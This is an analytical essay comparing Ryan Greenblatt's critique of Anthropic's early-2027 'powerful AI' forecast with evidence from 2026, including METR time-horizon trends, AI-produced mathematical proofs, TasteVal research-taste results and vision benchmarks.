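Greenblatt gave Anthropic some credit for publishing a forecast at all, but he wanted one that could turn out false. From Amodei's description of powerful AI he derived three things that such a system should be able to do:

- **AI research.** It advances AI with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as the field would move with human labour.
- **Other science.** In most relevant fields, it can take over virtually all the research work that people could do remotely at any one company or laboratory, once it has enough context.
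- **Office work.** It can do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Computing power might not stretch to all of them at once, but it should cover perhaps a quarter or more of such work in America.

He will count the forecast as false if AI obviously can do none of these by the start of July 2027, which is his charitable reading of "early 2027". He expects the first ability to be the easiest to judge, at least for people inside the companies, because the companies will try hard to automate their own research. That ability could also arrive without the others. If AI could run AI research by itself in July 2027 but could not yet replace a chemist or an accountant, the forecast would not be clearly false, but the AI would not count as powerful AI either.

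Greenblatt's deadline fits the blog post he was testing, but it is too early for Amodei's own statements. The period Amodei gave in Paris lasts until December 2027, and the one he gave at Davos lasts until January 2028. If July 2027 passes without powerful AI, Anthropic's "we expect" forecast will have failed, while Amodei's own forecasts will have about six months left.

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%, and considered even that very concerning. He thought AI at least this capable was plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten. He objected to the date, and to make his objection concrete he worked out what would have to happen first for powerful AI to arrive by then.

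Greenblatt started from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development. In that scenario, something like powerful AI arrives in September 2027. He judged that by October 2025 the real world had reached only the scenario's June 2025. The remaining 27 months of events would have to fit into the 17 months before March 2027, so each stage would have to take about 60% as long. In the table below, a speed-up of 2 means that AI helps a company as much as doubling the speed of all its research engineers would.

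| Month | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8 | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 | Usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | 5 | Usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | No longer limited by engineers | Does virtually all research engineering |
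| February 2027 | No longer limited by engineers | Does virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | No longer limited by engineers | Powerful AI |

He expected progress to be three or four times slower than this, so December 2026 would look roughly like March 2026 in the table.

His main reason was a trend measured by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's work) that the model completes half of the time. Time horizons had grown exponentially for years, and extending the trend to the end of 2026 gave 16 hours at a 50% success rate but only three hours at 80%. Because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, Greenblatt guessed that the 50% horizon on ordinary engineering tasks inside an AI company would be about half as long, or 8 hours, while the forecast required AI that could do all of the engineering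 by then.

Greenblatt considered several ways this trend might break. The first was Amodei's own mechanism, AI that speeds up AI research before it can do all of it. Greenblatt agreed that this shortens timelines, but engineering is only one of the things research depends on. He estimated that making engineers effectively ten times faster might make AI progress only about 70% faster. A large algorithmic breakthrough could also break the trend, but he thought breakthroughs that large happened about once a decade. Some people expected a jump from better reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks, but he had argued against that separately.

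Time horizons might also begin to grow faster than exponentially. A model that reliably notices and repairs its mistakes can in principle keep working on a task of any length, so each doubling could become easier than the last. Greenblatt accepted this possibility but thought the effect was unlikely to arrive almost in full within the next two doublings, as the forecast required.

He had more sympathy for people who distrusted the time-horizon trend altogether. In eighteen months, AI had gone from barely being able to do software engineering on its own to being fairly good at it, and it looked likely to master every benchmark anyone could name within a year or two. Perhaps time horizon was the wrong thing to extrapolate, and another year and a half would be enough. He therefore gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineering more than ten times faster by the end of 2026. Even full automation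 of engineering by then would not have convinced him that powerful AI was coming early in 2027. METR compares models with good engineers, but to replace a company's staff, AI would have to beat its best engineers at their hardest problems. The last few missing skills may also be the hardest to train. He thought one to four years might pass between automated engineering and powerful AI.

This last gap seems to me the part of the critique least supported by his evidence, since it rests mostly on judgement. The trend argument is better supported and is also the part that events have since tested.

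### What a hit or a miss would prove

Anthropic gave no probability with its forecast. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, "could emerge" perhaps 25%, and Greenblatt used about 50% for the sake of argument. The strength of the result as evidence will depend on which probability is used, because it is measured by comparing how likely each side thought the result was.

Suppose Anthropic meant 50%. Greenblatt gave a miss a probability of 0.94 and Anthropic gave it 0.50, so a miss favours Greenblatt by 0.94/0.50, or 1.9 to 1. A hit favours Anthropic by 0.50/0.06, or about 8 to 1. Someone who initially trusted the two equally would put 65% on Greenblatt after a miss and 89% on Anthropic after a hit. If Anthropic meant 25%, the ratios fall to 1.25 and about 4, and a miss would raise that person's confidence in Greenblatt only from 50% to 56%.

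Greenblatt thought Anthropic should admit to a miss, but he warned against making too much of a single one, so he wanted intermediate forecasts. Scoring a dozen small disagreements month by month can show which of two views is more accurate much sooner than scoring one large one. But Anthropic never endorsed his month-by-month path, so if actual progress falls behind it, he may have refuted either Anthropic's view or only his own reconstruction of it.

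He also wrote in advance how he would revise his forecast. If engineers were working three times faster by June 2026 and AI usually completed multi-week tasks, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to about 15% and give it even odds of arriving by the start of 2031. He would also move his even-odds date for full automation of AI research to around the middle of 2029. Even if progress had followed the path for eight months, then, he would still have thought powerful AI by early 2027 unlikely. If 2026 went as he expected, he thought it would "pretty dramatically falsify" Anthropic's outlook.

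### How other forecasters moved in 2026

By spring 2026, Greenblatt had raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He gave the new figure in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering). Both figures concern AI research only, so they do not replace his 6% estimate for powerful AI.

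Several new models in a row had beaten his expectations, and METR's time horizon had doubled roughly every three and a half months in 2025. He had also watched AI complete software projects that would take people months or years, when a machine could easily check the results. On such projects, the model writes tests and revises its program until it passes them, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. In November he had expected time horizons on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. He now thought the factor was about 20, and possibly well over 100. Time horizons on these tasks already seemed to be growing faster than exponentially, an effect he had thought unlikely to matter so soon.

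Greenblatt's own trials showed the limits of this. On two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth with little help. On a hard AI research problem, it did between a few days' and a little over a week's worth, because it was poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue. Most AI research needs expensive experiments or good judgement, and he thought that at the current pace AI was at least several years from matching the best researchers' judgement. LeCun and Wolf had made much the same distinction between solving problems with checkable answers and choosing what to work on. Greenblatt's results support their view of where AI is weak, but also show how much software work it can do without that skill.

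Even after this revision he was much more cautious than Amodei, who had written in January that AI might build its own successor without human help in one to two years. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had given March 2028 as an internal goal for automated AI research, but said the date could be quite wrong.

The AI Futures Project also moved its forecasts earlier that spring. Its "automated coder" milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually every mental task, a milestone much closer to powerful AI, moved about a year and a half earlier.

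Their next update barely changed the dates but gave more evidence for them. One new method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, a gain of 1 over normal speed, and expected that gain to double every five months. An automated coder would require a speedup of about 20 times, or a gain of 19, which would take a little over four doublings, or 21 months. Extrapolating revenue and time horizons gave him similar dates. The group also judged that events were moving 70 to 90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, and calculated that at 75% the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. All these dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it.

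## How the forecasts compare with what AI could do by December 2026

In early December 2026, the periods covered by Amodei's Davos and Paris forecasts both had about a year left. If AI still lacked some property of powerful AI, that did not yet make him wrong, but AI would have to gain that property in that time for the forecasts to come true.

### Intelligence

Amodei's first property is that the AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Models have reached that level in mathematics, but the evidence from other fields is weaker, so AI has only partly met the standard.

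Progress on the most famous problem was very fast. In August an unreleased research version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function whose zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Anthropic reported that the attempt produced a new result about primes, but Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

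The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis itself and not a similar statement. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false one.

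Alpöge did part of the work himself. By his own account, he set out to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the right version of that setting for the full problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Quanta Magazine contrasted his months of expert guidance with the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt (cited in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The October release is therefore better evidence of what a model can do without a mathematician's guidance. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI solved 372 major open problems, under 10% of those it was given. That rate is only weak evidence against the AI's ability, since great mathematicians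 also fail at most famous problems.

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Their formulas are identical except that half of the determinant's terms have a minus sign. The minus signs make the determinant quick to compute, and the conjecture holds that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Anthropic proved that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an n-by-n grid grows at least as fast as 2 to the power c(log n)^(4/3), for some positive constant c. No polynomial number of steps is enough, because n^k equals 2 to the power k log n (with logarithms to base 2), and c(log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n however large k is. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place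 of 4/3.

In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this the year's most important result in his field "for now". He said the related P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, is still far out of reach. Circuits that only add and multiply, he explained, may be much weaker than ordinary computers. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he advised against expecting AI to settle P versus NP soon. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, was less willing to guess. He asked, roughly, "Tomorrow? Next week? Next month?" and said nobody knew.

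A recent OpenAI proof bears on Wolf's objection that models cannot contradict what they have learned. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^ω steps, and researchers had tried since the late 1960s to find the smallest possible ω. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) says colleagues often told him with extreme confidence that it was 2. OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. A model trained on the experts' writing would have learned that they expected 2, yet it reached a different answer. But people had posed the question half a century earlier, so Wolf can still say that AI has not done the equivalent of inventing Go.

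Amodei's list of fields also includes programming, biology, engineering and writing. Jack Clark said in October that AI systems were more capable and efficient than the vast majority of software engineers. That satisfies the Davos wording, but it is a lower bar than a Nobel Prize. In biology, Clark said, researchers have used AI to design viruses from scratch and identify drug candidates, and drugs that AI largely designed are in clinical trials. In most of these examples, scientists use AI as an instrument, and a drug in trials may still fail. Writing has no equivalent of Lean, so whether a model can produce an "extremely good" novel is partly a matter of taste. Overall, one field is clearly at the required level and another is close, which falls short of "most fields".

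### Working alone for days or weeks

AI can now sustain a long project with little human help when a machine can check the work. In August, a team of Claude agents spent eleven days turning the 1990s proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean code, which a computer can check. Anthropic reported that people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. Since the proof already existed, the project is better evidence that AI can sustain long work than that it can produce original mathematics.

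Research is a harder test because it requires deciding what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of that skill on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested acted as a "Researcher" and could only describe experiments and interpret their results. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran each experiment on a single graphics chip and reported back. The 24 human experts, recruited from organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, sent their ideas to the same coding agent, so better programmers had no advantage. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing within five days.

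Claude Opus 5.5 was an estimated 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task (95% range 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. The range for Fable 5.1, the next model reported, includes 1, so it may be no more efficient than the best expert.

Because a fixed agent did all the coding, the result does not directly show that Opus 5.5 could do the whole job. Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether the division mattered by letting Opus 4.8 play both parts. It scored 0.80 alone and 0.84 through the coding agent, which is no real difference. The more serious limits are in the tasks:

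- **The researcher never chose the problem.** Jaffe and Sherburn count that choice as a significant part of research taste, and they did not measure it.
- **Every task came with a quick, reliable score.** On four tasks they hid the score, and an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54. The comparison is unfair to the model, since the experts had seen their scores, and four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop.
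- **Models were worse at telling a real improvement from luck.** The strongest people first measured how much results varied between identical runs. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

The paper also sorted 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either. The tasks probably don't reward invention, or 40 hours of computing is too little for it.

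In the spring, Greenblatt thought AI was at least several years from matching the best researchers' judgement. TasteVal suggests that AI matched them sooner than he expected on one part of that judgement, designing the next experiment. It gives no evidence against his view of the rest.

### Vision, tools and reliability

Powerful AI should use every channel a remote worker has, more skilfully than the most capable humans. Models have access to these channels but do not yet use them that skilfully, especially in vision.

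*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested 24 models on 522 tasks that people solve by looking, and attributed 53% of the failures to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. The most common mistakes were missing a decisive visual cue and misidentifying an object, person or role. When five or more models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, so asking a second model would often not help. On 16% of the 2,876 items in *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models originally tested failed in all three runs. GPT-6 Astra, added later, ranked first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities.

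AI vision is stronger on some tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) has questions about where objects are, often after one has moved. On questions that depend on a distance, such as how many objects are near another, people scored 71.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 85.6%. The model and the people answered different sets of questions, so the gap is only a rough guide. People often answered as if nothing had moved.

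Small error rates matter more in long jobs. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and never notices a mistake, it has a 54% chance of completing twenty steps without an error. The odds are better in real work, because a good agent checks itself. But an employer who gives a model a week's work needs to know how badly it can perform, and an average score doesn't show that.

AI systems partly have the fourth property, the ability to control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Clark described them as "increasingly able" to run laboratory equipment remotely. In his Davos interview, Amodei made general skill at robotics part of the second threshold, which he did not date, so its absence does not count against his forecast for the first.

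### Millions of fast copies

This is the hardest property to judge, because outsiders cannot count the copies a company runs. Published projects give only a minimum. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the Riemann proof probably contains more Lean than people have ever written. Alpöge's timeline for the proof begins on 6 October. If Claude wrote all 17 million lines between then and 20 November, it produced nearly 400,000 a day. A single copy working at 100 times human speed could do that only if a person could write nearly 4,000 lines a day, so Claude must have been running as many copies. Hundreds or thousands would have been enough, however, which is fewer than the millions Amodei specified.

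The copies can certainly cooperate. The agents on the Fermat project divided up the theorem, checked one another's statements and proved them in parallel.

An average TasteVal attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, so one expert attempt cost as much as about 32 by the model. A model's speed is less of an advantage, because an experiment takes as long for a model as for a person. Amodei allowed for this in his definition, noting that the physical world or other software may limit the copies of a model.

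### Better than almost all humans at almost everything

The Davos threshold is lower than the one for powerful AI, and models are closer to it. They have passed it in mathematics and probably in designing AI experiments. According to Clark, they have also passed it in software.

Models now beat almost everyone at some very difficult tasks, which takes them a long way towards the threshold, but they have not met the "almost everything" part. "Almost everything" has to include everyday skills such as noticing the detail that matters in a picture. Models still fail at this, as *Humanity's Sixth Sense* shows, and miss things that are plainly visible. It also has to include jobs where performance can't be scored quickly, and the evidence is thinnest for those.

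### Slow adoption and the economy

An AI system that is better than almost everyone at almost everything, at a thirtieth of the price, should eventually change how much people produce and how many have jobs. Clark said in October that AI was already altering the world's economic trajectory. A sceptic could answer that if employment and productivity figures barely change, models must fall short of that threshold.

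Slow adoption is another possible explanation. A firm that wants a model to do its accounts has to give it access to them, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and reorganize other people's jobs around it. Official figures lag behind adoption, and the most impressive models are only months old. Low unemployment is also weak evidence about what AI can do, because people whose tasks a machine takes over may find other work or use the machine to do more of the same work.

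The argument has limits. Powerful AI should need less rearrangement than earlier technologies because, by definition, it takes instructions and asks questions as a remote employee does. AI companies also face the fewest obstacles to using it, since they know the models best and pay the least for them. These companies would be the first to need far fewer staff if models could do nearly all of their work, yet Clark describes researchers who produce more code, not ones who have become unnecessary.

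People can also cite slow adoption indefinitely to explain why AI has had no effect, unless they say when the effect should appear. Amodei's essay suggests five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, the period in which he expected enormous changes. If models pass every test in 2027 and productivity still shows no effect by the mid-2030s, slow adoption will be a weak explanation.

### Models that nobody outside can test

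Most of these tests use models that anyone can buy, but the companies also have unreleased models. The Chinese journalist 张 (2026) reported in *两大AI公司同日公布"VP≠VNP"问题证明* that Anthropic credited its proof of VP ≠ VNP to an internal research version of Claude.

This matters because Amodei predicted what would exist, not what would be on sale. A country of geniuses that never left Anthropic's data centres would still make him right. Public tests therefore set a minimum, and a modest lead could put the true level well above it. Efficiency on TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If an internal model were six months ahead on that trend, it would be about nine times as efficient as the best expert, not 2.3 times. (The six months are an assumption, not a reported figure.)

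Companies choose which successes to publish and usually keep failures private, so Fortnow's figure of under 10% is valuable because it includes failures. Amodei, who can see Anthropic's internal models, evidently did not think in September that they had reached critical levels of capability. Public models are not always far behind internal ones. Aaronson reported that Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues had found a faster way to compute the minimum-weight network connecting a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. The three researchers said the main ideas came entirely from GPT-6.2 Astra, which is publicly available.

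### Has the singularity begun?

Clark (2026) thinks the singularity has begun. By "singularity" he means a period in which AI speeds up scientific and technical progress so much that people struggle to keep up. He made the case in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October, which he published in *Import AI 477*. For half a century, he argued, ideas have become harder to find, and countries have needed more and more researchers to keep discovering things. AI now adds to that labour. It changed software first, and Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. He expects science and robotics to follow, because largely the same models work in all these fields.

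Progress has clearly sped up in some fields. After OpenAI's October release, Fortnow wrote that theoretical computer science had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades, if the proofs held up. The Riemann proof followed six weeks later. Superforecasters had recently given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a famous set of mathematical challenges, by the end of the year.

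But Clark's claim is about science as a whole, and most of his best examples come from mathematics and code. Williams suggests that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not carry over to much else, so models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still "struggle to plan a wedding". Proofs are unusually easy to check, and producing them requires no materials or waiting for patients to recover. Clark's figure for code has a similar weakness, because ten times as much code does not mean engineers are ten times faster and, as Greenblatt had argued, faster engineers speed up AI progress by much less than their own gain.

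Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety whom Mowshowitz quotes, takes a position between these two. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. If he is right, the weakness Williams describes would not stop AI from improving itself, and the improved AI might no longer have that weakness.

TasteVal gives some support to both sides. The models' efficiency has grown much faster since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months since 2023, without accelerating. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the probability that better research taste alone could sustain an accelerating loop rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill on small, quickly scored tasks grows at the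 same rate as skill in the companies' own research.
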